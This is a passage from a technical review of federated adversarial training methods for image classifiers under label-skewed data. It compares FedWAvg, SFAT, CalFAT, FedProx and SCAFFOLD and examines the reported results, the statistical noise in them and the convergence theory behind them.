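| Mean of 12 models | IID | 4-class | 2-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 27.5 | 22.8 | 8.0 |
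| FedWAvg, q = 1 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 9.0 |
| FedWAvg, q = 10 | not reported | 23.3 | 11.3 |
| FedProx | 21.6 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| FedGate | 27.8 | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 27.8 | 16.1 | 6.1 |

The half-point gain with four classes per client does not hold across models. At q = 1, FedWAvg beats FedAvg on six models and loses on the other six. At q = 10, it wins on only three, and its average is higher only because ViT-B with the CLS head rises from 14.41% to 21.11%. Without that model, FedWAvg's average at q = 10 would be 0.1 points below FedAvg's.

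With two classes per client, FedWAvg with q = 10 beats FedAvg on ten of the twelve models. Aldahdooh and colleagues write that FedWAvg did better with every model except TNT-S with the VIS head, but their results contain a second exception, ViT-S with the VIS head, which scored 13.36% with FedAvg and 13.30% with FedWAvg. That difference is trivial, but they also used the better of two values of q for each model when comparing FedWAvg with FedAvg. With q = 1 alone, FedAvg is ahead on five of the twelve.

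The gain in robustness comes with slightly lower clean accuracy under the 2-class partition, where the mean falls from 71.2% with FedAvg to 69.6% at q = 10. Under the 4-class partition, the mean stays at 85.7%. In ordinary training on the 2-class partition, FedWAvg at q = 1 raised mean accuracy from 85.1% to 85.7%, but only because TNT-S with the CLS head rose from 71.31% to 84.78%. The other eleven models lost 0.6 points on average.

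### Most of the gain comes from two networks

In the 2-class results, the benefit of cosine-similarity weighting is uneven across networks. Each figure is the mean robust accuracy over three heads, in per cent.

| 2-class partition | FedAvg | q = 1 | q = 10 | Gain at q = 10, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 11.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| T2T-14 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
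| TNT-S | 10.8 | 10.4 | 10.7 | −0.1 |

ViT-B and T2T-14 account for about 90% of the total gain. ViT-B is the best case for FedWAvg, since all three of its heads gain six to nine points, and it also gains about three points under the 4-class partition.

The result for T2T-14 is less convincing. Its average more than doubles but stays below the 10% that a model would score by always giving the same answer. A model can move from 4% towards 10% by becoming less sensitive to its input, without learning to recognize anything under attack. Under the 4-class partition, FedWAvg at q = 10 lowered T2T-14's robust accuracy from 13.9% to 12.7%.

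FedWAvg's weights change only when the clients' cosines differ, so the theory behind it would explain this pattern if the clients' heads drifted by more unequal amounts in ViT-B than in ViT-S or TNT-S. Aldahdooh and colleagues plot the weights for ViT-S, T2T-14 and TNT-S but not for ViT-B, so this explanation is hardest to check for the network with the largest gain.

Even at q = 10, FedWAvg's average is only 1.3 points above the 10% that a constant answer would score. Seven of the twelve models exceed 10%, compared with five under FedAvg. The models were also tested on the same attack the clients trained on, and a stronger attack could remove the margin. In Chen and colleagues' label-skewed experiments, changing from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered MixFAT's robust accuracy by more than four points. A similar drop here would put the FedWAvg average below 10%.

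### Could the gain be chance?

The IID results give a rough idea of the noise, because FedWAvg is almost the same algorithm as FedAvg on IID data. In the run that Aldahdooh and colleagues plot for ViT-S, every weight stays within about 0.001 of 0.2. Yet the scores of the two methods have a root-mean-square difference of 1.2 points over the twelve models. The ViT-S scores differ by at most 0.11 points, while the ViT-B scores differ by about two, with FedWAvg lower each time. ViT-B, the network that gains most from FedWAvg, therefore also seems to be one of the noisier ones, although its gain of six to nine points is still well above that noise.

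Results probably vary more between runs on two-class partitions than on IID ones. On CIFAR-10, *FedReason* (2026) reports that FedAvg reaches 87.34 ± 0.34% accuracy under a Dirichlet partition with parameter 0.5, and 65.72 ± 4.80% with parameter 0.1. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), which trains on clinical data, also reports substantial variation between FedAvg runs with identical settings at 0.1. Neither experiment used adversarial training, where the size of the spread may differ, but a three-point difference between two single runs under strong skew is very weak evidence that one method is better.

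The mean gain of 3.4 points across twelve models is more reliable than the gain for any one model, but the twelve comparisons aren't independent. Three heads share each network and its pretrained weights, and every model may have been trained on the same assignment of classes to clients. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a standard error of about 1.0 point, which would make a gain this large unlikely to arise by chance. Treating the four networks as the units of comparison raises the standard error to about 1.7 points. The gain is then two standard errors above zero, which is weak evidence with only four networks.

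Aldahdooh and colleagues report each run's best robust accuracy over the 50 rounds and don't mention a validation set, so they appear to have picked the best round using the test images. That inflates every score, especially those of unstable runs. Anyone who also picks the better value of q for each model inflates FedWAvg's score again.

Repeating the important comparison, FedAvg against FedWAvg with q = 10 on the 2-class partition, would be practical. Two more runs of each method for all twelve models would make 48 adversarial runs. At about six hours per run, they would take about twelve days on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card.

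### Would a gentler start do the same job?

An earlier experiment without attacks suggests that the FedAvg baseline could be much stronger. *Rethinking Architecture Design for Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also trained an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-S with FedAvg on five clients that held two CIFAR-10 classes each. The model reached 91.5% accuracy after four rounds and finished about 37 points above a ResNet-50's 59.68%, which puts it at roughly 97%. Aldahdooh and colleagues' ViT-S with the CLS head reached only 83.52% in 50 rounds of ordinary training with FedAvg on the same kind of partition.

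Aldahdooh and colleagues say they kept the client count, partitioning, learning rates and number of rounds used by Qu and colleagues. In fact, Qu and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, 50 more, but their model passed 91.5% in four rounds, so it didn't need the extra 50 to get ahead. Two other differences look more important. Qu and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps, which is nearly two rounds, and they clipped gradients, scaling down any whose length exceeded 1. They found that clipping stabilises training and speeds up convergence on highly skewed partitions. Aldahdooh and colleagues list neither technique among their settings, and in FAT they start with a learning rate of 0.1, more than three times the rate that both groups used for ViT-S in ordinary training.

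FedWAvg's weights differ noticeably from FedAvg's only in about the first ten rounds, when it reduces the influence of clients whose heads turn a long way. Warm-up and gradient clipping would keep the heads from turning so far. FedWAvg might therefore be correcting a problem that these techniques would prevent, in which case its advantage would shrink once both rules used them. The same problem could also explain some of the robustness that FedAvg loses when each client holds only two classes. Comparing the two rules under attack, with warm-up and clipping, would test both possibilities, but Aldahdooh and colleagues don't report that comparison.

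### FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedGate fall below FedAvg

The other three methods try to limit client drift during local training. With FedProx's penalty for moving away from the global model $\theta_t$, client $k$ minimizes

$$F_k(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2$$

where $F_k$ is its adversarial loss and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step instead. Client $k$ keeps an estimate $c_k$ of the direction in which its own data pulls the model, the server keeps the corresponding estimate $c$ for all clients, and a local step with learning rate $\eta$ becomes

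$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla F_k(\theta) - c_k + c\big)$$

If a client with only cats and ships keeps pushing the "dog" score down, $c_k$ contains that push, and subtracting it should cancel much of the effect. FedGate follows a similar idea. Haddadpour, Kamani and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Federated Learning with Compression*, as part of their work on reducing communication. It handles differences between clients' data with local gradient tracking, in which each client adjusts its steps using an estimate of the global gradient.

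All three have lower average robust accuracy than FedAvg on both skewed partitions. Only eight of the 72 comparisons on individual models are exceptions, and seven of those are under the 2-class partition, with scores below 10%. Reporting the best round doesn't explain the deficit, because it should have helped FedGate and SCAFFOLD, which converged unstably on skewed data.

Aldahdooh and colleagues expected these methods not to outperform FedAvg, because Qu and colleagues had found that transformers converge well on skewed data even without special corrections. That would explain why the methods didn't improve the results, but not why they lost seven points.

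An unsuitable penalty probably explains FedProx's poor results. The method loses about six points even on IID data, where there is little harmful drift to prevent, and it converges slowly on every partition. The setting μ = 0.1 comes from Qu and colleagues, who tuned it for ResNet-50, without attacks, on a moderately skewed partition. A penalty tuned for transformers under attack might do better, so this comparison doesn't rule out FedProx.

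SCAFFOLD and FedGate need another explanation, because they slightly outperform FedAvg on IID data. They compute their corrections from gradients at earlier versions of the model. PGD makes new adversarial examples as the model changes, so an old correction may point in the wrong direction by the time a client applies it. This can't be the only cause, because both methods were less accurate than FedAvg even in ordinary training on the 2-class partition, where no attack changes the images. Mean accuracy there was 85.1% with FedAvg, 81.9% with FedProx, 81.6% with FedGate and 80.1% with SCAFFOLD.

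SCAFFOLD does not always fail under strong skew. In the ordinary training experiments of *FedReason*, it reached 70.52 ± 2.72% on CIFAR-10 at Dirichlet 0.1. This was the best average of any method and almost five points above FedAvg, although the spreads overlap. The poor results with federated transformers are therefore a reason to test SCAFFOLD before using it for federated adversarial training, but they do not show that drift correction fails in general.

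### What the methods cost

FedWAvg adds almost no overhead, which is an advantage over the drift-correction methods. The overhead figures below are for ViT-S, whose parameters take up 84 MiB (about 88 million bytes).

| Method | Upload per client per round | Download per client per round | Extra client memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84 MiB | 84 MiB | none |
| FedWAvg | 84 MiB | 84 MiB | none |
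| FedProx | 84 MiB | 84 MiB | 84 MiB |
| FedGate | 84 MiB (disputed) | 84 MiB (disputed) | 84 MiB |
| SCAFFOLD | 168 MiB | 168 MiB | 84 MiB |

The FedGate figures are uncertain because Aldahdooh and colleagues contradict themselves. They list the same communication for FedGate as for FedAvg in a table, but when discussing the table they say that both SCAFFOLD and FedGate use twice as much bandwidth.

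SCAFFOLD's doubled upload can also be avoided. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) describes an equivalent version in which clients upload one set of numbers instead of two and the local updates are unchanged. This version wouldn't improve SCAFFOLD's robust accuracy, since it trains the same model.

Communication is probably not the main constraint with five institutions. A full FedAvg run transfers a total of 41 GiB between the server and all clients for ViT-S, and 161 GiB for ViT-B. Generating adversarial examples multiplies local computation by about 4.5 under every method, so for most users a drift-correction method's lower robust accuracy is a bigger drawback than its traffic.

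### When only one client holds a class

The earlier five-client example suggests a structural problem with FedWAvg under the 2-class partition. Only one client has horses and trucks, so giving that client a low weight also gives those two classes a low weight.

The objection depends on how the experimenters assigned classes to clients. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe the partition only as two classes per client, but they say they follow Qu and colleagues, whose 2-class split gives each client "an exclusive subset of classes". Each class therefore very probably had only one holder. The 4-class case is less clear. In Qu and colleagues' version, one client has two classes and the other four have four each, which makes 18 assignments for ten classes, so at least two classes must have only one holder. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe four classes for every client, which makes 20 assignments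 and could give each class two holders.

With the five invented cosines used earlier and q = 10, the most favoured client had a weight of 0.263 and the least favoured had 0.107. If each client has two equally common classes, FedAvg gives each class 10% of the total weight. FedWAvg gives 13.1% to each of the most favoured client's classes and 5.4% to each of the least favoured client's. This is like removing almost half of the horse and truck images from the training data and adding images of two other classes. An attack could make this imbalance matter more by weakening the evidence in the image.

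Every client also pushes down the scores of the eight classes it doesn't have. Under FedAvg, the client that has the "horse" class raises the "horse" score with a weight of 0.2, while the other clients lower it with a combined weight of 0.8. If the horse client's weight falls to 0.107, the others' combined weight rises to 0.893.

The rule may even favour the wrong clients. A client whose classes the global model recognizes poorly has a high loss and large gradients, so its head is likely to change direction more than other clients' heads. FedWAvg then reduces the influence of the client whose updates could most improve the global model. *OmniMed-FL* raises a similar concern about rules that defend against malicious clients, namely that reducing the weight of unusual updates under severe skew may discard genuine information about rare classes, though it doesn't measure this.

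Aldahdooh and colleagues don't discuss the objection, but two of their results could help answer it. They prove that no client's weight reaches zero, and find that the weights return to about 0.2 after roughly ten rounds. If the horse client had a weight of 0.107 for ten rounds and 0.2 for the other 40, its average weight would be 0.181, only about 9% below an equal share. Training in the later rounds could make up for the horse client's low weight in the first ten.

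However, any real benefit of FedWAvg also has to come from the first ten rounds. If weighting in those rounds can raise ViT-B's robust accuracy by seven points, it may also harm the classes that had low weight at the time.

A better reply is that a client whose head changes direction a lot improves the global model on its own classes but damages it on the other eight, and giving that client less weight limits the damage. Whether this outweighs the lost improvement on the client's own classes is an empirical question. The higher average at q = 10 favours FedWAvg here, because the test set is balanced and the average therefore counts every class equally.

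Aldahdooh and colleagues report no accuracy for individual classes, so we still can't tell which classes improved. ViT-B's average of 13.4% under FedWAvg could mean about 13% on every class, or 67% on two classes and 0% on the other eight. The second model would be useless for most purposes, and its two robust classes might be those of the client with the highest weight.

An experimenter could test this objection by recording each client's weight in every round and measuring clean and robust accuracy for each class under both FedAvg and FedWAvg. If the objection is right, classes held only by a client with a low weight in the first ten rounds should be less robust under FedWAvg than under FedAvg, or at least gain less robustness than the other classes. Some classes are harder regardless of weight, such as cats and dogs, which are easy to confuse, so the experimenter should repeat the test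 with different pairs of classes on each client.

The objection would weaken with more clients, because several of them would usually hold each class, and giving one a low weight would do less harm. Aldahdooh and colleagues plan experiments with 50 and 100 clients under Dirichlet partitions. They predict that FedWAvg's advantage will persist and perhaps grow, because they expect clients with less data to drift by more unequal amounts. They also plan to test CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, and to train a ResNet-50 under the same conditions.

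In the convolutional comparison, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation would be a poor baseline for judging an aggregation rule. Batch normalisation rescales features using statistics from each client's own batches. Qu and colleagues replaced it with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, and this change alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 59.68% to 86.20% in ordinary training on the 2-class partition. That gain is far larger than any that FedWAvg has produced.

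## Does weighting clients by their adversarial loss work better?

It is unclear whether loss weighting works better than cosine-similarity weighting, because nobody seems to have compared them under the same conditions. The evidence for loss weighting is stronger. On a skewed CIFAR-10 split with five clients, Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT) beat plain FAT by 4.6 points of robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, averaged over repeated runs. But SFAT helps about as much on IID data, so it looks more like a general improvement to FAT than a remedy for missing classes.

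### How the server chooses which clients to favour

Zhu and colleagues proposed SFAT in 2023 to counter the way local attacks amplify client drift. Each client trains adversarially as usual, then sends the server its model and its average loss on its own attacked images. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data. It then multiplies the weights of the $\hat K$ clients with the lowest results by $1+\alpha$ and the other clients' weights by $1-\alpha$, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\hat K$ is at most half the number of clients.

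With five equal clients, one favoured client and $\alpha = 0.2$, the multipliers are 1.2 for the favoured client and 0.8 for each of the others. They add up to 4.4, so the favoured client gets 1.2/4.4 ≈ 0.273 and the others get 0.8/4.4 ≈ 0.182 each. (The published pseudocode, read literally, divides by the number of clients twice, so anyone reimplementing SFAT should check that the weights add up to one.)

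SFAT's weights depend only on the order of the clients' losses, so a client with a loss of 1.500 gets the whole bonus over one with a loss of 1.501. FedWAvg gives clients with nearly equal cosines nearly equal weights, and its weights even out after about ten rounds. SFAT's weights stay unequal until the end of training because some client always has the lowest loss.

When clients have different amounts of data, the sort can favour a small client even if its loss is high. A client with 6,000 images and a loss of 2.0 ranks ahead of one with 13,500 images and a loss of 1.0, because 6,000 × 2.0 = 12,000, which is less than 13,500.

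### Why the slack objective is a lower bound

Let $a_k = (n_k/n)F_k$ be client $k$'s contribution to the overall adversarial loss $F$, and number the clients so that $a_1$ is the smallest. Before rescaling, SFAT replaces $F$ with

$$F^{\alpha} = (1+\alpha)\sum_{k \le \hat K} a_k + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k > \hat K} a_k$$

Subtracting this from the original loss leaves

$$F - F^{\alpha} = \alpha\Big(\sum_{k > \hat K} a_k - \sum_{k \le \hat K} a_k\Big) \ge 0$$

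The difference can't be negative, because the second sum contains the smallest contributions and has no more terms than the first. So $F^\alpha$ is a lower bound on $F$, and it gets looser as $\alpha$ grows.

Suppose five equal clients have losses of 1.0, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and one favoured client, the slack loss is 1.28. Most of the drop from 1.5 occurs because the coefficients add up to 0.88 instead of 1. Dividing by 0.88 to correct for this gives a loss of 1.45.

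A lower bound is an odd thing to minimise. Pushing down an upper bound on a loss guarantees that the loss is small too, but pushing down a lower bound normally doesn't. Here there is a partial guarantee, because the slack loss can also be written as

$$F^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)F + 2\alpha\sum_{k \le \hat K} a_k$$

Losses aren't negative, so $F$ is at most $F^\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or 1.25 times the slack loss at $\alpha = 0.2$. The same formula shows that SFAT rewards a low overall loss plus an even lower loss on the clients already doing best.

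### What the convergence theorems gain and give up

The first of two theorems by Zhu and colleagues treats training as if it were centralised and bounds the average squared gradient of the slack loss. With equal clients, the bound is the one for ordinary adversarial training multiplied by

$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{\hat K - (K - \hat K)}{K}$$

For five clients, one of them favoured, and $\alpha = 0.2$, this factor is 0.88, which is also the sum of the coefficients before rescaling. The apparent 12% improvement comes from that sum being below one. Multiplying any loss by 0.88 shrinks its gradients without making training easier. With weights that add up to one, the same argument gives a factor of exactly 1.

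The second theorem covers federated training and replaces the data shares in the FedAvg bound discussed earlier with SFAT's weights. Uneven weights make the noise term larger. If all clients are equally noisy, this term is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which rises from 0.200 to 0.207 in the example. The heterogeneity term may shrink or grow, depending on the clients' losses. Zhu and colleagues accept that the theorem therefore does not establish whether SFAT converges faster than plain FAT in general, but they argue that it does if the heterogeneity term shrinks enough near the optimum.

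In exchange, SFAT's bound now measures the distance to the lowest slack loss, and a model that reaches it may not minimise the average loss over all clients. The theorem's assumption of a bowl-shaped loss is also doubtful, because the slack loss includes the smallest of several client losses, and the smallest of several bowl-shaped functions can have more than one low point.

Ding, An and colleagues, in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. SFAT divides two terms of their bounds, including the one for heterogeneity, by

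$$r_\alpha = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2\hat K}{K}$$

At $\alpha = 1/6$ with a fifth of the clients favoured, $r_\alpha$ is 1.08, so those terms shrink by about 7%. They vanish as $\alpha$ approaches 1, but the server would then ignore four fifths of the clients in every round, so the formula is a poor guide to choosing $\alpha$. In experiments on SVHN with up to 40 clients, Ding and colleagues found that SFAT reduced the gap between training and test accuracy for suitable values of $\alpha$. A smaller gap doesn't imply higher accuracy, since a model that has learned nothing also has no gap.

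### Results on convolutional networks

Zhu and colleagues used the five-client split of Shah and colleagues, in which each client holds 92% of the examples from two classes and 2% of those from each other class. They trained a Network-in-Network model on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with ten local passes per round and 10-step PGD at 8/255. SFAT gave one client extra weight, with $\alpha = 1/6$ under FedAvg and $1/11$ under FedProx and SCAFFOLD. The figures are percentages, averaged over repeated runs.

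| CIFAR-10, 5 clients | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, plain FAT | 58.13 | 32.56 | 29.17 |
| FedAvg, SFAT | 63.36 | 37.14 | 31.66 |
| FedProx, plain FAT | 59.95 | 33.83 | 30.11 |
| FedProx, SFAT | 62.04 | 36.64 | 31.83 |
| SCAFFOLD, plain FAT | 61.44 | 34.08 | 31.03 |
| SCAFFOLD, SFAT | 63.16 | 37.33 | 33.32 |

SFAT improves all three methods under both attacks and also improves clean accuracy. With FedAvg, the gain under AutoAttack is 2.5 points, which is only about half the gain under PGD but still well outside the spread between runs (0.03 points for FAT and 0.70 for SFAT).

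Under AutoAttack, SFAT gained about half a point or less on CIFAR-100, but on SVHN its average gain over the three methods was about the same as on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 runs used a ResNet-18, 20 clients and a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the SVHN runs used a small convolutional network, five clients and a limit of 4/255.

| AutoAttack, FAT → SFAT | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
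| CIFAR-100 | 12.23 → 12.45 | 12.01 → 12.44 | 15.29 → 15.80 |
| SVHN | 66.59 → 68.89 | 65.76 → 68.84 | 67.19 → 68.37 |

On CIFAR-10, SFAT's lead under 20-step PGD was 2.1 points with 10 clients, 3.0 with 20, 2.8 with 25 and 1.4 with 50. But the partition may not have been equally skewed at each client count. If Zhu and colleagues kept the 2% setting, the formula for the main classes gives 100 − 49 × 2 = 2% at 50 clients, the same as for every other class, so the split would be IID.

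SFAT also raised robust accuracy from 22.20% to 24.14% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with 455 clients. The usual federated task on CelebA is to decide whether a person is smiling. If that was the task here, neither model is usefully robust, because always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

The IID results, which come from single runs of FedAvg on CIFAR-10, are harder to reconcile with the idea that SFAT works by countering skew.

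| | 20-step PGD, IID | 20-step PGD, skewed | Loss from skew, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT | 37.43% | 32.58% | 4.9 |
| SFAT | 42.78% | 37.17% | 5.6 |

Under AutoAttack, SFAT reduces the accuracy lost to skew from 4.8 points to 3.8. So it raises robustness overall by several points, but most of the damage from the skewed partition remains.

### FedProx and SCAFFOLD do help here

FedProx and SCAFFOLD both lowered the robust accuracy of federated transformers, but they raised it for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, even without SFAT. Under AutoAttack, FedProx gained 0.9 points over FedAvg and SCAFFOLD gained 1.9. SCAFFOLD with plain FAT reached 31.03%, which is within the spread of SFAT with FedAvg (31.66 ± 0.70%). On CIFAR-100, SCAFFOLD alone gained 3.1 points under AutoAttack and SFAT alone gained 0.2. A federation that can handle SCAFFOLD's extra traffic might do better to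 start with that method and add SFAT afterwards.

Several things could explain the difference from the transformer results, including the networks used and each client's few images of every class. For FedProx, the strength of the penalty could well be one of them. Zhu and colleagues set μ to 0.01, while Aldahdooh and colleagues used 0.1. On SVHN, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered plain FAT's accuracy under PGD from 68.44% to 67.15%. That drop is in the right direction but far too small to account for a six-point loss.

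The FedProx runs also cast doubt on the explanation that SFAT works by reducing drift. On the CIFAR-10 split with equal amounts of data, client drift after 100 rounds was 23.49 with plain FAT and 21.86 with SFAT, a reduction of 7%. FedProx reduced drift by 46%, to 12.61, but gained less than a third as much robust accuracy under PGD as SFAT did.

### Reversing the weights

Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite weighting, lowering the weight of the client with the lowest loss, and called this Re-SFAT. Their test is the best evidence that the direction of the weighting matters. The weights in this table follow from their settings, with five clients and FedAvg.

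| Weight of the lowest-loss client | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.259 (SFAT) | 63.44% | 37.17% | 90.60% | 73.12% |
| 0.231 (SFAT) | 62.26% | 35.83% | 91.25% | 71.72% |
| 0.200 (plain FAT) | 57.45% | 32.58% | 91.24% | 68.87% |
| 0.167 (Re-SFAT) | 50.45% | 27.86% | 90.03% | 64.35% |
| 0.130 (Re-SFAT) | 40.47% | 24.36% | 89.46% | 58.64% |

On both datasets, each increase in the weight of the lowest-loss client raises robust accuracy. (The first row's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 36.17% in one published table but 37.17% in several others.) However, raising $\alpha$ above 1/6 could lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

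The same weighting lowered accuracy in ordinary federated training without attacks, so its benefit seems to depend on adversarial training. Gradually lowering $\alpha$ to zero during training was slightly worse than keeping it constant, which fits with plain FAT losing its robustness late in training.

The effects are surprisingly large for such small changes in weight. Lowering one client's weight from 0.200 to 0.130 reduces clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17 points. On IID data the clients are interchangeable, and which one has the lowest loss in a given round is mostly chance, yet favouring that client raised accuracy under PGD by five points. An easy control would be to favour a randomly chosen client in each round. If that also helped, the benefit would come from uneven averaging rather than from any information about the client in its loss.

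### A low loss may mean easy classes

A client's adversarial loss depends on its classes as well as its model. Suppose one client holds aeroplanes and frogs and another holds cats and dogs. Telling cats from dogs under attack is harder, so the second client may have the higher loss in every round even if its training is going well. SFAT would then keep giving less weight to the classes that need the most training. The sole-holder objection to FedWAvg also applies here if no other client has cats and dogs, although SFAT's weights are less extreme. At $\alpha = 1/6$ with five clients, its lowest weight is 0.185, compared with 0.107 for FedWAvg at q = 10 in the worked example.

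A client's loss falls as it unlearns the classes it is missing, so a low loss can be a symptom of the problem. Zhu and colleagues concede that a smaller loss doesn't always indicate a less biased model, but rely on the Re-SFAT results to show that favouring clients with low losses works anyway. In their split, however, every client has some images of every class, which limits how much it can unlearn. Ding and colleagues' method also assumes that a high loss indicates a heterogeneous client, but they don't measure whether it does.

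SFAT conflicts directly with worst-case fairness. Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019, trains for the least favourable mixture of clients:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(\theta)$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are weights that add up to one. If any weights are allowed, the maximum puts everything on the client with the highest loss, and SFAT moves weight the other way. Zhu and colleagues write that agnostic federated learning does worse than plain FAT, but the experiment they cite tests Re-SFAT. Re-SFAT takes weight from the best client and spreads it equally over the rest, which is in the same spirit but isn't the same algorithm.

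The results for individual clients are fairly reassuring. In one CIFAR-10 run, the favoured client changed from round to round, and all five clients were favoured about equally often. On SVHN, SFAT raised robust accuracy on held-out data from each of the five clients, by 0.05 to 1.51 points. The client with the lowest accuracy gained most (from 61.97% to 63.48%), so at least in this run, favouring the best clients didn't hurt the worst one. A partition that gives one client only hard classes would be a tougher test.

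Unequal class sizes could bring the problem back. *FedCART* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing FAT methods typically assume classes are balanced across the whole federation. If some classes are rare everywhere, the clients that hold them may have high losses because the global model performs poorly on those classes, or they may have low losses because they have little data.

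### When only some clients train adversarially

*Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025), the extended version published in the April 2026 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, mainly adds SFAT*, a method for federations in which some clients train adversarially and others train on unaltered images. It combines their models with a hierarchical aggregation scheme.

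Such federations are likely in practice, because some devices are too weak for adversarial training.

The original SFAT would probably fail in a mixed federation. Suppose three clients report losses of about 1.5 on attacked images and two report losses of about 0.2 on clean ones. The server would give extra weight to one of the two clients training on clean images in every round, although its model has had no training against attacks. The two kinds of loss aren't comparable, so a sensible scheme has to rank clients within each group, or at least treat the groups differently, before merging them.

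### Comparing SFAT with FedWAvg

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe FedWAvg as another way to implement SFAT's principle, using the angle of the classification head instead of the loss. But they didn't run SFAT, and they describe the earlier convolutional results as reference points rather than a controlled comparison.

SFAT's 4.6 points and FedWAvg's 3.4 aren't comparable because the networks, partitions and test attacks all differ, and FedWAvg's gain comes from single runs. SFAT was tested more thoroughly, but not on the 2-class partition, where low loss is least reliable.

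The two rules may not favour the same clients. A client that has almost completely unlearned eight classes could have both the lowest loss and the head whose direction has changed most, so SFAT would raise its weight and FedWAvg would lower it. Checking this would take a single FedAvg run on a 2-class partition, with the server recording each client's loss and cosine in every round. Ranking the clients by each measure would show whether the rules agree before anyone ran a full comparison.

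## Can changes to training offset the missing classes?

Changing how clients train can restore most of the clean accuracy lost to label skew, but so far it has restored much less robustness. CalFAT, which corrects each client's class scores for its local class frequencies, beat plain PGD training on skewed CIFAR-10 by almost 18 points of clean accuracy, but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. CalFAT and the four other client-side methods below date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores are not a guide to the current best. Newer proposals retrain the classification head on the server or use a pretrained model.

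### How CalFAT calibrates the logits

Clients with different class frequencies learn different probabilities for the same image, even when each learns perfectly. The remedy of Chen and colleagues is to build the frequencies into the training loss, so that the model doesn't have to learn them. If client $k$ has $n_{k,c}$ images of class $c$ among its $n_k$ images, its loss for an image with label $y$ is

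$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y + \log \pi_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c + \log \pi_c}} = -\log\frac{\pi_y e^{z_y}}{\sum_c \pi_c e^{z_c}}, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{n_{k,c}}{n_k} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive constant. Consider again the blurry picture that is four times as common among cats as among dogs. Client A has nine cats for every dog and should answer 36 to 1, while client B has the reverse and should answer 4 to 9. With the calibrated loss, both can give the right answer using the same logits, with "cat" ahead of "dog" by log 4, because the added terms supply the 9 to 1 and the 1 to 9. The finished model leaves the added terms out, so it treats all classes as equally common.

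For a class the client doesn't have, $\pi_c$ equals $\delta$, which nearly removes the push that makes clients unlearn absent classes. The next table reuses the invented probabilities from the earlier example, in which a client holding only cats and ships trains on an attacked picture of a cat. The two classes are equally common, and $\delta$ is 0.001.

| Class | On this client? | Derivative, ordinary loss | Derivative, calibrated loss |
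|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true label) | yes | −0.70 | −0.066 |
| Ship | yes | 0.02 | 0.062 |
| Dog | no | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Seven other classes together | no | 0.18 | 0.001 |

The total push against absent classes falls from 0.68 to 0.004. Most of the remaining training signal helps the client distinguish cats from ships, and the client has examples of both.

The constant $\delta$ determines how much of the push remains. In this example the total is 0.04 at $\delta$ = 0.01 and 0.26 at $\delta$ = 0.1, and it approaches the ordinary 0.68 as $\delta$ grows, because the frequencies then have little effect. If $\delta$ were zero, log π would be minus infinity for the absent classes, and they would drop out of the loss. Chen and colleagues include $\delta$ for numerical stability and don't discuss its effect on the push.

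CalFAT also changes the attack used in training. PGD normally raises the loss on the true label, but here it raises the divergence between the calibrated probabilities for the clean and attacked images:

$$-\sum_c \tilde p_c(x)\,\log \tilde p_c(x+\delta_x)$$

Here $\tilde p_c$ is the calibrated probability of class $c$ and $\delta_x$ is the change to the image. If a client has cats and ships but no dogs, making a cat look like a dog hardly changes these probabilities, so the attack mostly makes cats look like ships. A real attacker can aim for any of the nine wrong classes.

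### What a client still can't learn

Calibration keeps a client's model from unlearning a missing class, such as dogs, but provides no information about what dogs look like. If the client holds two equally common classes, cats and one other, and $\delta$ = 0.001, the "dog" logit can be about 6.2 above the "cat" logit before the loss treats the two answers as equally likely. The model could therefore classify the client's own cats as dogs with little increase in loss.

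This matters most in the 2-class partition with no shared classes, where 40 of the 45 pairs of classes never occur together on one client. Under the ordinary loss, the client with cats lowers the score for "dog" on its pictures of cats, and the client with dogs does the reverse. This is a crude way to learn the difference between cats and dogs, but it is the only one available, and calibration suppresses it along with the harm it causes. A very small $\delta$ may therefore be the wrong choice for that partition.

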